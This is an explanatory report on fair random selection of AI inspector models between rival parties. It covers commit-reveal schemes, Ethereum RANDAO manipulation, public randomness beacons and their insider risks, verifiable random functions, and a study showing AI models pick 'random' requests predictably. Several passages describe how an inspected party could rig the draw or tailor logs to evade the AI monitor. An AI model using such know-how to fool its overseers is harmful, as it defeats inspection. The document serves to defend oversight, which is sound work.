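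Unicorn, which Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed in 2015, doesn't use commitments. Each party publishes its number before a deadline. The parties then combine the numbers and run the result through the delay function to get the seed, which is still random as long as at least one party is honest. A party can wait until the last second to see everyone else's number, but it cannot work out in time which number of its own would produce a seed it wants. It can also decline to publish, but it has to decide without knowing what the seed would be.

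Cornucopia adapts Unicorn for millions of participants, such as everyone who buys a lottery ticket. A coordinator collects the numbers, puts them in a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. Each participant gets a proof that its own number is in the tree. The coordinator cannot steer the result. It can leave people out, but they will notice. A handful of states do not need this, because they can publish their numbers in full. Bicorn would save the states more effort, because it skips the slow calculation when everyone behaves honestly.

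All these methods depend on an assumption about speed. Suppose the parties have ten minutes to publish their numbers and the delay function takes an hour on the fastest known machine. A party with a secret machine more than six times as fast could try out a number before the deadline. Inspections can allow a much wider margin. If the calculation takes a day, the secret machine would have to be more than 144 times as fast. The parties must also trust that nobody has found a mathematical shortcut.

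### Shuffling the order

One party must still reveal last, but *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) chooses that party at random. Each party picks a secret, hashes it, hashes the result again, and publishes the second hash as its commitment. The parties then reveal their first hashes and combine them to compute a random order. They reveal their secrets in that order, and the hash of all the secrets is the seed. Every party pays a deposit to take part. On Ethereum, a draw among three parties cost about $4.46 in fees at late-2024 prices.

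With ten parties and one cheat, the cheat is last only one time in ten, so its chance of meeting one of four models rises from 50% to 52.5%. With two parties, it is last half the time and its chance is 62.5%. The cheat may do better still, because the last party in the first round of reveals can see the order before anyone else and refuse to reveal if it does not like its place. The method therefore seems better suited to a large group than to two rivals. Lee and Gee leave the security proofs to future work.

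### What has happened on Ethereum

RANDAO, Ethereum's random number generator, is the largest running example of the last-revealer problem. Ethereum is a public ledger kept by about a million "validators", accounts whose owners have locked up about $80 billion in total as a guarantee of good behaviour. Every 12 seconds, one validator may add a block of entries and earn a reward. Its block must include a number that its secret key fixes in advance, so the validator cannot pick one that favours it. After 32 turns, the combined numbers determine which validators get a later set of turns.

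A validator can still withhold its block, which leaves its number out and forfeits the reward. An owner whose validators hold the last k turns can therefore choose among 2ᵏ results, as in the table of conspirators above. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) computes the most an owner can gain by withholding. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues) adds a stronger tactic, in which the owner also gets other people's blocks thrown out of the ledger.

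| Share of the locked money | Share of turns, withholding only | Share of turns, with both tactics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 40.29% |

These gains are small for most owners, and nobody seems to have taken them. Nagy and colleagues examined records from September 2022 to October 2024 and found no statistically significant sign of manipulation. The largest group, Lido, held about 28.5% of the money. In 12,883 sets of turns, it published all its final blocks even though withholding at least one would have won it more turns later.

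The small averages are not very reassuring, because an inspected party wants one particular result on one particular day. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) studies an attacker who wants a single valuable turn and starts working towards it many rounds ahead. According to a summary of the paper, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, an owner with 28% of the money could win a chosen turn 65% of the time, and one with 33% could do so 99.5% of the time. The 28% owner has an average of 24 results to choose from. A party choosing among 24 independent draws could get one favoured model out of eight about 96% of the time.

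The incentive to manipulate the draw also depends on the prize. When Alpturer and colleagues modelled a large bonus for holding five or more turns in a row, an owner with 35% of the money could earn about 14% more than by playing fair, compared with under 6% more when every turn was worth the same. A last revealer with no interest in the result can sell its choice to someone who does have an interest. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working contract for auctioning that choice. In an inspection agreement, a neutral third state that revealed last could also sell its choice.

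RANDAO remains open to this bias. Alpturer and colleagues calculated that fines for missed blocks near the end of each set of 32 could make honest behaviour the best strategy for owners of 5–10% of the staked money, but Ethereum's developers have only discussed such fines. The July 2026 draft by Wedderburn and colleagues would protect RANDAO against quantum computers but would still let a validator withhold its block. *Unpredictable RANDAO*, a proposal that has committees produce the numbers, would cut the attacker's choices from 2ᵏ to k + 1. Nagy and colleagues think that delay functions could remove the bias, but that they are hard to deploy and have demanding hardware requirements.

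### A choice for two rival states

For an ordinary inspection, the two states can avoid most of the problem without a penalty that anyone has to enforce. The inspecting side should reveal last, and if it refuses, that inspection should lapse. When B inspects A, the draw would go like this:

1. A publishes the fingerprint of its records and a commitment to its number.
2. B picks its number and publishes a commitment to it.
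3. A reveals its number.
4. B reveals its number, and the two numbers pick the model.

A never sees the result while it can still affect it, even if it stalls at the third step. Both commitments stay valid until A replies. B sees the result early, but if it refuses to continue, it only cancels its own inspection. B can discard draws it dislikes, but it cannot make A face a harsh model more than one time in eight. A late reveal by either side does no harm, so the deadlines can be generous.

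This depends on B keeping its number secret between the second and fourth steps. If A's spies learned it, A would know the result before revealing its own number, and could stall whenever it disliked the chosen model. B should therefore generate the number on a machine with no network connection, and both sides should treat a long stall by A as a refused inspection. No way of drawing numbers can stop A from refusing to hand over its records once it knows the model, but A would have to refuse openly.

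In some draws, no side would lose by a refusal. For example, when the parties draw a reserve model to join the pool, either might prefer a different one. Unicorn with a day-long delay suits these draws better. To guard against a party with a secret fast machine, the parties could add an outside number that appears only after the deadline. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar method, which mixes a future entry from a public ledger into the players' secrets.

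The kinds of cheating differ in how easily the other side can see them.

| Kind of cheating | What the other side sees |
|---|---|
| Changing a number after seeing the other side's | The revealed line does not match the published hash |
| Copying the other side's commitment | The revealed line carries the wrong name |
| Refusing to reveal | A gap in the record, but not the reason for it |
| Stealing the other side's number, or running the delay function on a secret fast machine | Nothing at the time, but some models may come up too often over many draws |
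| Agreeing on both numbers beforehand, to deceive a third state | Nothing, unless the third state contributes a number of its own |

Refusals to reveal are the hardest to judge, because a deliberate refusal looks the same as a lost connection. Timed commitments would help, since the other side could compute the missing number and see which model the refusal had avoided. Suppose four of the eight models are strict. If a party refused five times and avoided a strict model each time, the chance of that being an accident would be one in 32.

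Nagy and colleagues used a similar test on Ethereum. In 80 sets of turns, Lido missed at least one of its final blocks. If it had done so on purpose, it should have won unusually many later turns. It won 746, compared with about 752 expected by chance, so the misses were probably accidents. Two states that hold forty inspections a year might need many years to collect 80 refusals, and a state that cheated by refusing only once, at the most important inspection, would leave too little evidence for any such test.

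## Taking the random number from a public beacon

When two parties generate a random number together, one of them has to reveal its contribution last, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two agreed on their contributions beforehand. A randomness beacon is a public service that issues fresh random numbers, produced by neither party, on a fixed schedule. The parties name one of its future outputs, wait for it to appear, and use it as the seed.

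The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed beacons in 1983 for strangers who want to sign a contract at a distance. Neither wants to sign first, because the other could then keep the signed copy and decide later whether to honour it. In Rabin's scheme, they exchange signed promises that take effect only if the beacon's next number matches one they have picked, and they repeat this until the numbers match. A party that stops halfway through an exchange gains only if the beacon's next number matches, which is very unlikely if the range of numbers is large.

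Some proposed uses of public beacons are closer to inspection. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page from the US standards agency NIST, lists assigning court cases to judges and choosing officials for financial audits.

### A beacon with one operator

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a beacon since 2013 and still labels it a beta version. The beacon publishes a "pulse" containing 512 new random bits every 60 seconds. Each pulse also carries the time, a sequence number, the hash of the previous pulse and a digital signature. The signature shows that the pulse came from the holder of NIST's key. The hashes link the pulses in a chain, so changing an old pulse would break every link after it.

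Checking a pulse from years ago could mean following millions of links, so *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) adds shortcuts. In its example, a chain of nine pulses connects one from November 2019 to one from October 2022, skipping most of the roughly 1.5 million pulses in between.

Users can check the chain to confirm that nobody has changed a pulse since they first saw it, but they cannot use it to check how NIST chose the number. Kelsey and colleagues describe what an insider could do. Malicious software could replace the beacon's random values with an encrypted counter, which looks random to everyone except an accomplice with the key. A tampered clock could make the machine produce a day's pulses in an hour, leaving plenty of time to leak them.

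An insider could also steer the output. The published number is a hash of the whole pulse, so malicious software can try one random value after another until it gets a hash the insider wants. Kelsey and colleagues consider a signing device that makes about a million signatures a minute, which would let the software force a result that should occur once in a million pulses. Forcing the choice of a particular inspector out of eight would take only eight attempts on average. NIST could limit how fast the device signs, but outsiders cannot check that it does.

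### An insider and an unexplained number

A US lottery has already had such an insider. Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the association that ran Hot Lotto, a game sold in several states, and he also wrote the software that drew the numbers. He added a few lines of code that, under certain conditions, let him narrow the winning combinations to a few hundred on three dates a year. In December 2010 he bought the winning ticket for a jackpot of more than $14 million. The software behaved normally on all other days, so testing its output would have revealed nothing. He pleaded guilty in 2017. The internet company Cloudflare cited the danger of a corrupt insider as a reason for joining other organisations in a shared beacon.

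Conversely, an operator can be honest without anyone being able to confirm it. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. Part of each curve's definition came from hashing a "seed". Hashing stops anyone from choosing a curve directly, but someone could try many seeds and keep one that gives a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC.

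In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998 (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Valsorda reproduced the seeds with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). Before Claude's finding, the best available story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

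Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could pick any second in those two years, it would have had only about a billion choices, or barely 30 bits of freedom. Under the best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness, it would have needed 70 bits. Most specialists had trusted the curves, but others had doubted them for more than two decades because no one had published the method in advance.

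A billion choices are far too few to hide a weakness in a curve, but far more than anyone needs to rig a draw among eight inspectors. An operator who could pick any second within a minute would find one that selects its favourite model 99.97% of the time. Even with the mystery solved, about half of the seeds that met the known criteria are missing from the standard, and nobody knows why. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the method produced one acceptable seed, which went unpublished, and then the one in use. An inspection draw could not tolerate such a gap, because the freedom to skip one result would give as much influence over the outcome as the last revealer's freedom to refuse.

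### A number that needs many signers

The League of Entropy is a group of organisations that jointly run a beacon using software called drand. Cloudflare, Protocol Labs, the University of Chile and two Swiss institutions founded it in 2019, and its members now include University College London and the Ethereum Foundation. In October 2023 the network had 23 computers, or nodes (drand, 2023). The League's fastest public network, quicknet, produces a random number every three seconds.

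An adversary can tamper with a beacon that has one operator by taking over only that operator, as Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* points out. In the League, each member holds only a share of the signing key, and the beacon produces a number only when enough members sign.

As a simple example, suppose there are three members, any two of whom can sign. The secret key is 5, and members 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 8, 11 and 14. These shares lie on a straight line that starts at 5 and rises by 3 each step. Any two members can draw the line and find the key where it starts. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. For larger groups, a curve replaces the line, so more points are needed to determine it.

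The members can sign without revealing their shares. Suppose a public rule turns the next round's number into 7. Each member multiplies its share by 7, giving 56, 77 and 98, and publishes the result, called a partial signature. Anyone can double the first and subtract the second, which gives 112 − 77 = 35. The partial signatures of members 1 and 3 give the same answer, (3 × 56 − 98)/2 = 35. This is the full signature, 5 × 7, although nobody has used the key itself.

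With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 35 by 7 and find the key. The real scheme uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy and no one knows a practical way to divide. The members also create the key without a dealer. Each makes up a secret line and gives every member one point on it. Each member then adds up the points it received, and the totals lie on a new line that nobody has seen.

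A round then runs as follows.

1. When the round is due, each member signs the round's number with its share and sends the partial signature to the others.
2. Anyone who has enough partial signatures combines them into the full signature.
3. The hash of the full signature is the random number.
4. Anyone can check the signature against the group's public key, which stays the same from round to round.

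Only one signature is valid for each round, whichever members take part, so the members cannot try again for a better number. Even all of them together could not change a round's number without replacing the public key, which users would notice.

drand's members could learn the number early by pooling their shares. drand's documentation requires the threshold to be more than half of the members, so with 23 members it is at least 12. If it is 12, any 12 members could together compute every future round and tell an inspected party years ahead which models it would face. Outsiders would see no sign of this. Any 12 members could also stop the beacon by refusing to sign. Raising the threshold makes it harder to learn the numbers early but easier to stop the beacon.

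a16z crypto considers an honest majority a reasonable assumption for a small, vetted group like the League. Independent operators may still run the same faulty software, though. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw that entered the code in June 2024 and stayed there until a member reported it in February 2025. One rogue member could have sent commands on behalf of the others, expelled them one by one, lowered the threshold to its own nodes and recovered the whole key. The developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody used the flaw on any major network, because the expulsions would have been obvious. For eight months, though, the 12 conspirators that the mathematics demands could have been one.

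### The quantum beacon in Colorado

In 2025 the University of Colorado Boulder and NIST opened the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which supplies random numbers daily, according to Help Net Security's *CURBy*. The beacon measures pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose measurements match more closely than any instructions fixed in advance would allow. A Bell test checks for this closer match. If the measurements pass, something unpredictable must have happened in the laboratory. The beacon then processes the results into 512 random bits.

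The Bell test gives the operators a way to check their own equipment that NIST's older beacon and drand lack. Outsiders must still trust that the operators ran the experiment and kept the results secret until publication. NIST's project page also distinguishes assurance for the people running such an experiment from proof for observers who do not control it.

CURBy's builders developed a system called Twine to protect the record. It marks each set of data with a hash and lets several organisations keep linked hash chains. The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers* describes it as a way to trace every step. Twine lets users detect later changes to the data, but not an early leak.

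| Beacon | Operators | New number | Who could learn it early | Who could steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | One US agency | Every 60 seconds | An insider | An insider |
| drand (quicknet) | 23 nodes in October 2023 | Every 3 seconds | A threshold of members together, at least 12 of 23 | No one, once the key exists |
| CURBy | A US university and NIST | Daily | An insider | An insider who can fake the experiment's data |

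NIST appears twice in the table, so a state that distrusts the American government gains little by using both of its beacons.

### Naming the round

Kelsey and colleagues advise users to fix everything about the draw before the beacon's number exists. For an inspection, that means the following steps.

1. The parties publish a statement naming the beacon, its public key, the exact round, the rule that turns the number into an inspector, and what happens if the round does not appear.
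2. The inspected party publishes the fingerprint of its records.
3. Everyone waits for the round.
4. Each party reads the number, preferably from more than one address, checks the signature and saves a copy.
5. Each party hashes the number together with the hash of the statement. The result is the seed.

Including the statement ties the seed to one inspection, so inspections that use the same round get unrelated seeds. Saving a copy matters because someone who stole a beacon's signing key and controlled its database could show different people different histories.

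With drand, the parties can name the round by its number. Quicknet issued its first round at 15:09:27 UTC on 23 August 2023 and has a fixed interval of three seconds, so the round due at noon UTC on 1 March 2027 is number 37,033,012.

The round must be named before its number is published. NIST's beacon issues 1,440 pulses a day, so an official who could choose among them afterwards would find about 180 that select any given model out of eight. When users cannot publish a statement naming the round beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default time of noon UTC, so that nobody can suspect them of having searched for a convenient one. The inspected party must also submit its fingerprint before the number is published, and if it is even five minutes late, the agreement should always move the draw to a later round. A gap of a day or more between fingerprint and round would also make it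 harmless for someone to assemble drand's partial signatures a few seconds before everyone else.

### When the beacon fails

Beacon interruptions are rare but do happen. A configuration change stopped the Algorand Foundation's blockchain beacon for about 23 minutes, according to the foundation's *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident*. The League of Entropy took its main network down for a planned relaunch in July 2020. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, put the main network's uptime at 100% and explained why two or three test networks had stopped for about 45 minutes. drand's status page showed no interruptions in the 90 days to 28 February 2026.

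Users' own software can fail even while the beacon works. In September 2024, many computers on Filecoin, a storage network that relies on drand, could not verify the beacon and fell behind. Pingoru's *Filecoin incident* (2024) lists the incident as lasting two hours and 17 minutes.

If the agreement does not cover an outage and the parties choose another round after the first has failed, whoever proposes the new round can look for one that suits them. A fallback agreed in advance can also be manipulated. drand's documentation describes an attacker who disables about half of the nodes, learns the number before anyone else, and then decides whether to release it. If the fallback were a different beacon, the attacker would have two draws to choose from.

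Waiting for a late number is safer where possible. Each quicknet random number depends only on the key and the round number, so a round published three days late gives the same result. If NIST's beacon skips a pulse, that pulse is never produced. One of the beacon's standard queries returns the next available pulse when the requested one is missing, so the rule must specify whether that substitute counts.

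An agreement between states may also outlast the beacon it uses. In 2023 the League retired one of its networks, fastnet, because of a fault in its signature format, and the members planned to delete their key shares. If an agreement had specified a fastnet round from the following year, that round would never have appeared. Romailler, in *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet*, advises users of public randomness always to have a way to move to another chain. A long agreement also needs a plan for quantum computers, since a large enough one could derive drand's private key from its public key and predict every round.

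### Dice, lotteries and share prices

A physical draw needs no software or secret key. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026, randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start audits of the election in 20 Georgia counties. The dice give a 20-digit number, which has more possible values than anyone could search in advance. People can watch the roll, write down the digits and later rerun any calculation that uses them.

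Watching a roll does not rule out loaded dice or stop an official from declaring an unwelcome roll invalid. Two rival delegations could instead each roll 20 dice of their own under cups, lift the cups together, and add each digit from one side to the matching digit from the other, keeping only the last digit of each sum, so that a 7 and an 8 give 5. As when the parties exchange numbers, the result is random if at least one side is honest. But the delegations would have to meet for every inspection, so dice seem best for occasional draws, such as choosing a reserve model for the pool.

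If the parties take the random number from lottery results, nobody has to travel to generate it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses public random numbers to choose ten volunteers for its nominating committee. *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* (Thomson, 2023) proposes a version that combines the results of three or four lotteries with a secret that an organiser committed to beforehand. The parties must announce the lotteries, the dates and the format for recording the results before any of the lotteries takes place.

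The organiser's secret also makes it quick to replace a chosen volunteer who drops out. Thomson acknowledges that the organiser will know who comes next and might not try very hard to reach the first choice. An inspection has the same weakness if someone who knows which model is next can declare that the chosen one isn't working.

Share prices are hard to predict but less suitable, because a trader who makes the last trade of the day can choose among several closing prices a cent apart. Each price gives a different seed, so a trader with about eight to choose from has a good chance of getting the model they want. Data suppliers also revise old prices after share splits, which could confuse anyone who checks the draw years later.

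### Combining sources

The parties can hash several sources together, so that one honest source is enough. This fails if someone can choose a source's number after seeing the others. If the seed combines a drand round with a NIST pulse issued a minute later, an insider at NIST already knows the drand number and can try different pulses until the combination selects the model they want.

Kelsey and colleagues designed NIST's format to prevent one beacon from choosing its value after seeing another's, provided both beacons are of the same type. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the next pulse will reveal. To combine two beacons at noon, a user collects both noon pulses within 45 seconds. At 12:01 both beacons reveal their values, and the user checks them against the commitments and hashes everything together. This is a commit-reveal scheme between the beacons, so a dishonest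 operator can still withhold its 12:01 pulse to avoid an unwanted result.

Putting drand last avoids the difficulty. Suppose the seed combines a NIST pulse from noon with a drand round from one o'clock. If NIST is dishonest, it still has to publish its pulse before anyone knows the drand number, so it cannot choose a pulse to suit that number. If a majority of drand's members are dishonest, they may know their own number years ahead, but they cannot change it to suit NIST's. They can only withhold it, which delays the draw but does not change the result as long as the parties wait for that number. The draw can be rigged only if dishonest people at both work together.

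### What rival states might accept

Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a number from the other's government. An honest majority in the League of Entropy is also a lot to ask of a state whose rival has a capable intelligence service, especially after the 2024 software flaw. Each state would probably insist that its own random number go into the draw, and could then accept a public beacon as an extra ingredient. When B inspects A, they could proceed like this:

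1. A publishes the fingerprint of its records, and both publish commitments to secret numbers. The agreement already names a drand round some days later.
2. A reveals its number, and then B reveals its own, at least a day before the round.
3. When the round appears, anyone can hash the two numbers and the beacon's number together to get the seed.

In the plain exchange of the last section, B could discard draws it disliked, and A could stall if its spies had stolen B's number. With the beacon, neither party knows the result when it has to reveal its number, so missing the deadline gains it nothing and the parties can name a new round. A third state can also see that A and B did not fix the result between them without the help of enough drand members.

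If one side secretly knows the beacon's future numbers, these extra protections are lost, but the result is still as random as in the plain exchange. A should still reveal before B, in case A is the side that knows them.

If the beacon fails, the parties should wait for the late round or, if the beacon has closed for good, meet and roll dice. They should not agree to use their two numbers alone whenever the beacon fails, because both would then know the fallback result a day before the round, and the side that liked it would have a reason to attack the beacon.

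Two companies that want to check each other would probably need less than this. A drand round named a week ahead would be enough for most such pairs, because bribing a dozen organisations would cost more than most commercial violations are worth.

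## Turning the number into an inspector, and how often to change

The parties now have a seed that nobody could predict or steer, and they need a rule that turns it into the name of a model. The rule takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but a careless version picks some models more often than others, and a party that can change any of the rule's inputs after seeing the seed can choose its own inspector.

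### From the seed to a model

The rule that takes the remainder of the seed needs two additions, a case number and a way to deal with leftover values:

1. Join the seed, the case number and a counter that starts at 0, and hash the result.
2. Read the first byte of the hash as a number from 0 to 255.
3. If the number is one of the leftovers, add one to the counter and go back to the first step.
4. Otherwise, divide the number by the number of models. The remainder is the number of the model that inspects.

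The case number lets the parties use one seed for several inspections. They have to assign the number before the seed appears, or A could try one number after another until it got the model it wanted.

Some byte values are left over when the number of models does not divide 256 evenly. With six models, 256 is 42 × 6 plus 4, so models 0 to 3 would each get 43 of the 256 values and models 4 and 5 only 42. Discarding the values 252 to 255 leaves every model with 42. A byte of 200 then selects model 2, because 200 is 33 × 6 plus 2. If the byte is 252 or higher, the program hashes again, which happens about 1.6% of the time.

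With six models the bias is tiny, with some chosen 16.8% of the time and others 16.4%, but it grows with the pool. One byte shared among 100 models would give models 0 to 55 three values each and the others two, so the first group would inspect 50% more often. Using the whole hash instead of one byte makes the bias too small to measure, but the discarding step takes almost no extra work and saves the parties from arguing about the bias.

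Thomson's process avoids remainders. It hashes the seed with each candidate's label, sorts the results and takes the lowest. For inspectors, the label could be the model's fingerprint in the sealed pool, with the case number added to the seed. Each model's hash then depends only on the seed, the case and its own label, so removing one model leaves the others in the same order. With remainders, removing a model changes nearly every pick. A seed of 83, for example, picks model 3 from a pool of eight but model 6 from a pool of seven. If a model drops out after the parties have drawn inspectors for ten cases, sorting changes the inspector only for the cases that model was going to inspect.

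### Unequal odds and conflicts of interest

Some pools need unequal odds, for instance when four of eight models are near copies and should together have the same chance as one ordinary model. The parties can give each copy one slot and each of the other four models four slots, which makes 20 slots. The program draws a number from 0 to 19 and looks up whose slot it is. Metis' *Selection and Rotation* describes the same method for a blockchain, where each candidate gets slots in proportion to the money it has locked up. Under the sorting rule, the parties can get the same odds by entering each ordinary model under four labels and each copy under one.

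A model should not inspect the company that built it, or a company whose logs under inspection the model wrote. The parties should list such exclusions before the seed appears, because anyone who can add one afterwards can veto the result. Thomson allows the organiser to skip an option only because of constraints agreed beforehand or for reasons nobody could have influenced.

He illustrates this with a committee that draws colours for a building after ruling out everything it considers blue. Blue comes second in the draw and the committee skips it. Later it needs a substitute and draws aqua, which some members think is blue. Aqua was not on the exclusion list, so it stays.

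A party could also create a conflict on purpose to try to get a model excluded. For example, A might hire the maker of the strictest model as a contractor a week before an inspection. The parties could prevent this by fixing the list of conflicts when they seal the pool. If a conflict arose later, the conflicted model would stay in the pool, and the program could draw a second model to read the same records. The list should also be short, because every exclusion makes the inspector easier to guess.

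### One inspector or a panel

The program draws three inspectors for a case by taking the first three in the sorted list. The parties then need a rule for combining the three verdicts, and the choice of rule matters more than the number of models. The table shows the chance that a violation passes inspection when some of the eight models in the pool would miss it.

| Models that the conduct fools | One inspector | Three, and any report counts | Three, and the majority decides |
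|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0% | 11% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 36% | 89% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

A majority vote helps when most models catch the violation and hurts when most miss it. If only one model in the pool can detect the violation in A's records, the other two models on a panel of three will always outvote it. A party that has tuned its conduct to the whole pool will be near the bottom of the table, where a panel is most useful and a majority vote does the most harm.

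The majority rule raises fewer false alarms when the records are honest. If each of three models wrongly reports honest records 2% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one model raises a false alarm in 5.9% of cases, while a majority does so in only 0.1%. The parties could let any single report start a closer look and require stronger evidence before they declare a violation.

### Fixing the conduct before the draw

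The draw protects only what the inspected party fixed before it learned the result. Suppose the parties draw and announce a model on 1 June to inspect A's June training runs. A then has a month to tailor its training and logs to that model. If they draw on 1 July instead, the June training has already happened and the fingerprint of A's logs is already public.

A might still rewrite the whole month's logs on 30 June, when it knows everything it needs to hide. Daily fingerprints make this harder. Each one covers the day's entries and the previous day's fingerprint, so A would have to invent each false entry on the day itself, without knowing what later entries would need to contain.

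An inspector model that works as an agent may ask for more files partway through. A answers these requests after the draw, so it could tailor its answers to the model that was drawn. To avoid suspicion, A can put every file the inspector might request into a Merkle tree before the draw and publish the root, as the parties do with the pool. When the inspector asks for a file, A hands it over with the codes that prove it was in the tree. A then cannot write a new file to suit the question, but it can still claim that a file never existed.

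This does not work for questions to A's engineers, or for an inspector that reads records as A produces them, because those answers and records do not exist yet. In these cases, A should not learn which model is inspecting until the inspection is over.

### Draws that stay private until the end

The inspecting side, B, could keep the result secret and announce it afterwards, but A would then have to trust that B had not chosen the model deliberately. A verifiable random function removes the need for that trust. It works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An inspection would run as follows.

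1. B creates a secret key and a public key, and registers the public key with A.
2. The parties draw the seed in the usual way.
3. B feeds the seed and the case number into the function with its secret key, and gets a random number and a proof.
4. B turns the number into a model by the agreed rule, and that model inspects.
5. When the inspection ends, B publishes the number and the proof, and A checks them against the public key.

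The function always gives the same number for the same key and input, and B cannot make a valid proof for a different number. A sees only the seed and cannot work out the number from it. A fresh commitment for every case would also work, but a verifiable random function lets B use one registered key for years, and each proof reveals only the result of its own case.

*Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies a version that uses elliptic curves. For example, with small numbers, if the public base number is 2 and B's secret key is 5, the public key is 5 × 2 = 10. A public rule turns the seed and the case number into another number, say 7. B multiplies 7 by the secret key to get 35, and the hash of 35 is the random number.

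B now has to prove that it used the same key for 10 and for 35. It picks a one-time secret number, say 4, and computes 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 7 = 28. It hashes 8 and 28 together with the three public numbers, 10, 7 and 35, to get a challenge, say 3. It then computes 4 + 3 × 5 = 19. The proof consists of 35, 3 and 19.

To check it, A computes 19 × 2 − 3 × 10 = 8 and 19 × 7 − 3 × 35 = 28, then hashes these with the public numbers and gets 3 again. If B had claimed 36 instead of 35, the second calculation would give 25, and the hash would not match. B cannot choose a convenient challenge, because the challenge comes from hashing the numbers that B would need to adjust. In this example, A could find the key by dividing 10 by 2. The real scheme prevents this by using points on an elliptic curve, as drand does.

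B must register its key before the seed exists. Otherwise it could keep creating keys until one led to the model it wanted, and with twenty keys it would have a 93% chance of finding one that did. The input must also include a fresh seed. If it were only the case number, B could work out the whole year's results for different keys before registering one, and choose the key with the most convenient results.

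An owner can rig even an early key. *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, by Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, points out that the original 1999 definition of these functions guarantees random-looking results only if the owner creates the key honestly. In one of the paper's attacks, the owner builds the parts of the key as successive powers of a single number. Every input then gives one of a fairly small set of results, about 33,000 for a 256-bit input, and the owner can predict them far better than chance. The paper shows how to bias nearly all existing designs that don't rely on an idealised hash function.

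The parties can avoid the problem by using the elliptic-curve version. Goldberg and colleagues say that its output stays unpredictable even with a maliciously made key, provided that the checker validates the key and nobody could foresee the input. Their RSA version lacks this protection, and they forbid its use where someone might craft a key.

A private draw also depends on A having no other way to identify the model. If A's staff operate the computer that runs the inspector, they may recognise the model by its size or speed. If B refuses to publish a proof, the verdict should not count, because B could otherwise run any model it liked and keep the draw hidden.

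### Why an AI model should not make the draw

Someone could also simply ask the AI agent that manages the inspections to pick an inspector at random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested four models on a similar job in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They told each model to send about 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer at random, ignoring their content. Each model saw one request at a time, labelled with a long random identifier.

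OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked 9 of 1,008 requests, close to the target. But five of the nine had identifiers in the lowest 1% of the possible range, which contained only six requests, and the other four had unusually low final digits. On a fresh set of 1,008 requests, it picked 17 of the 18 whose identifiers were in the lowest 1%, and no others. GPT-6 Luna picked four of the first 1,008 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 picked two, and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked none.

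So the model with the best rate was also easy to predict. Anyone who knew its pattern and could choose the identifiers could keep a request away from the reviewer. In an inspection, the inspected party often chooses the identifiers, because it numbers its own records.

The habit also causes errors even when nobody has manipulated the identifiers. Many computer systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, and those from September 2026 start about 0.64% of the way through the range. When Ezaki and colleagues asked Sol to pick 1% of requests with such identifiers, written without hyphens, it picked 37 of 48. When they asked for 0.5%, it picked none.

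Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request did not help, because all four then stopped picking anything. Adding a second model might not help either. In a related task, Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier 91–95% of the time, while independent choices would match about 53% of the time.

When the request included a random number, all four models followed it in 1,004 to 1,008 of 1,008 cases and picked all six requests whose number was below 1%. Six is a small sample for judging rare choices, and Gemini also picked four requests that it should have left alone. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that trusted code should generate the randomness. They did not test letting code make the selection too, but that is clearly the better design for choosing inspectors. The mapping rule takes a few lines of code and makes no mistakes of this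 kind. Anyone can rerun it and get the same answer, whereas a model's answer may change.

If the inspector model reads only a sample of A's logs, ordinary code should also use the seed to choose the sample. Otherwise A could number its records so that the incriminating ones are never chosen.

### A working relative

GenLayer is a blockchain network for settling questions that ordinary programs cannot answer, such as whether a hurricane hit Florida last week. The computers that settle them, called validators, each run a language model. According to GenLayer's 2025 post *Optimistic Democracy*, a verifiable random function draws five validators for each transaction. One of them, the leader, proposes an answer. The others answer the question with their own models and decide whether the leader's answer is equivalent to theirs. They submit encrypted votes and reveal them afterwards, as GenLayer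 explains in its documentation, and a majority decides.

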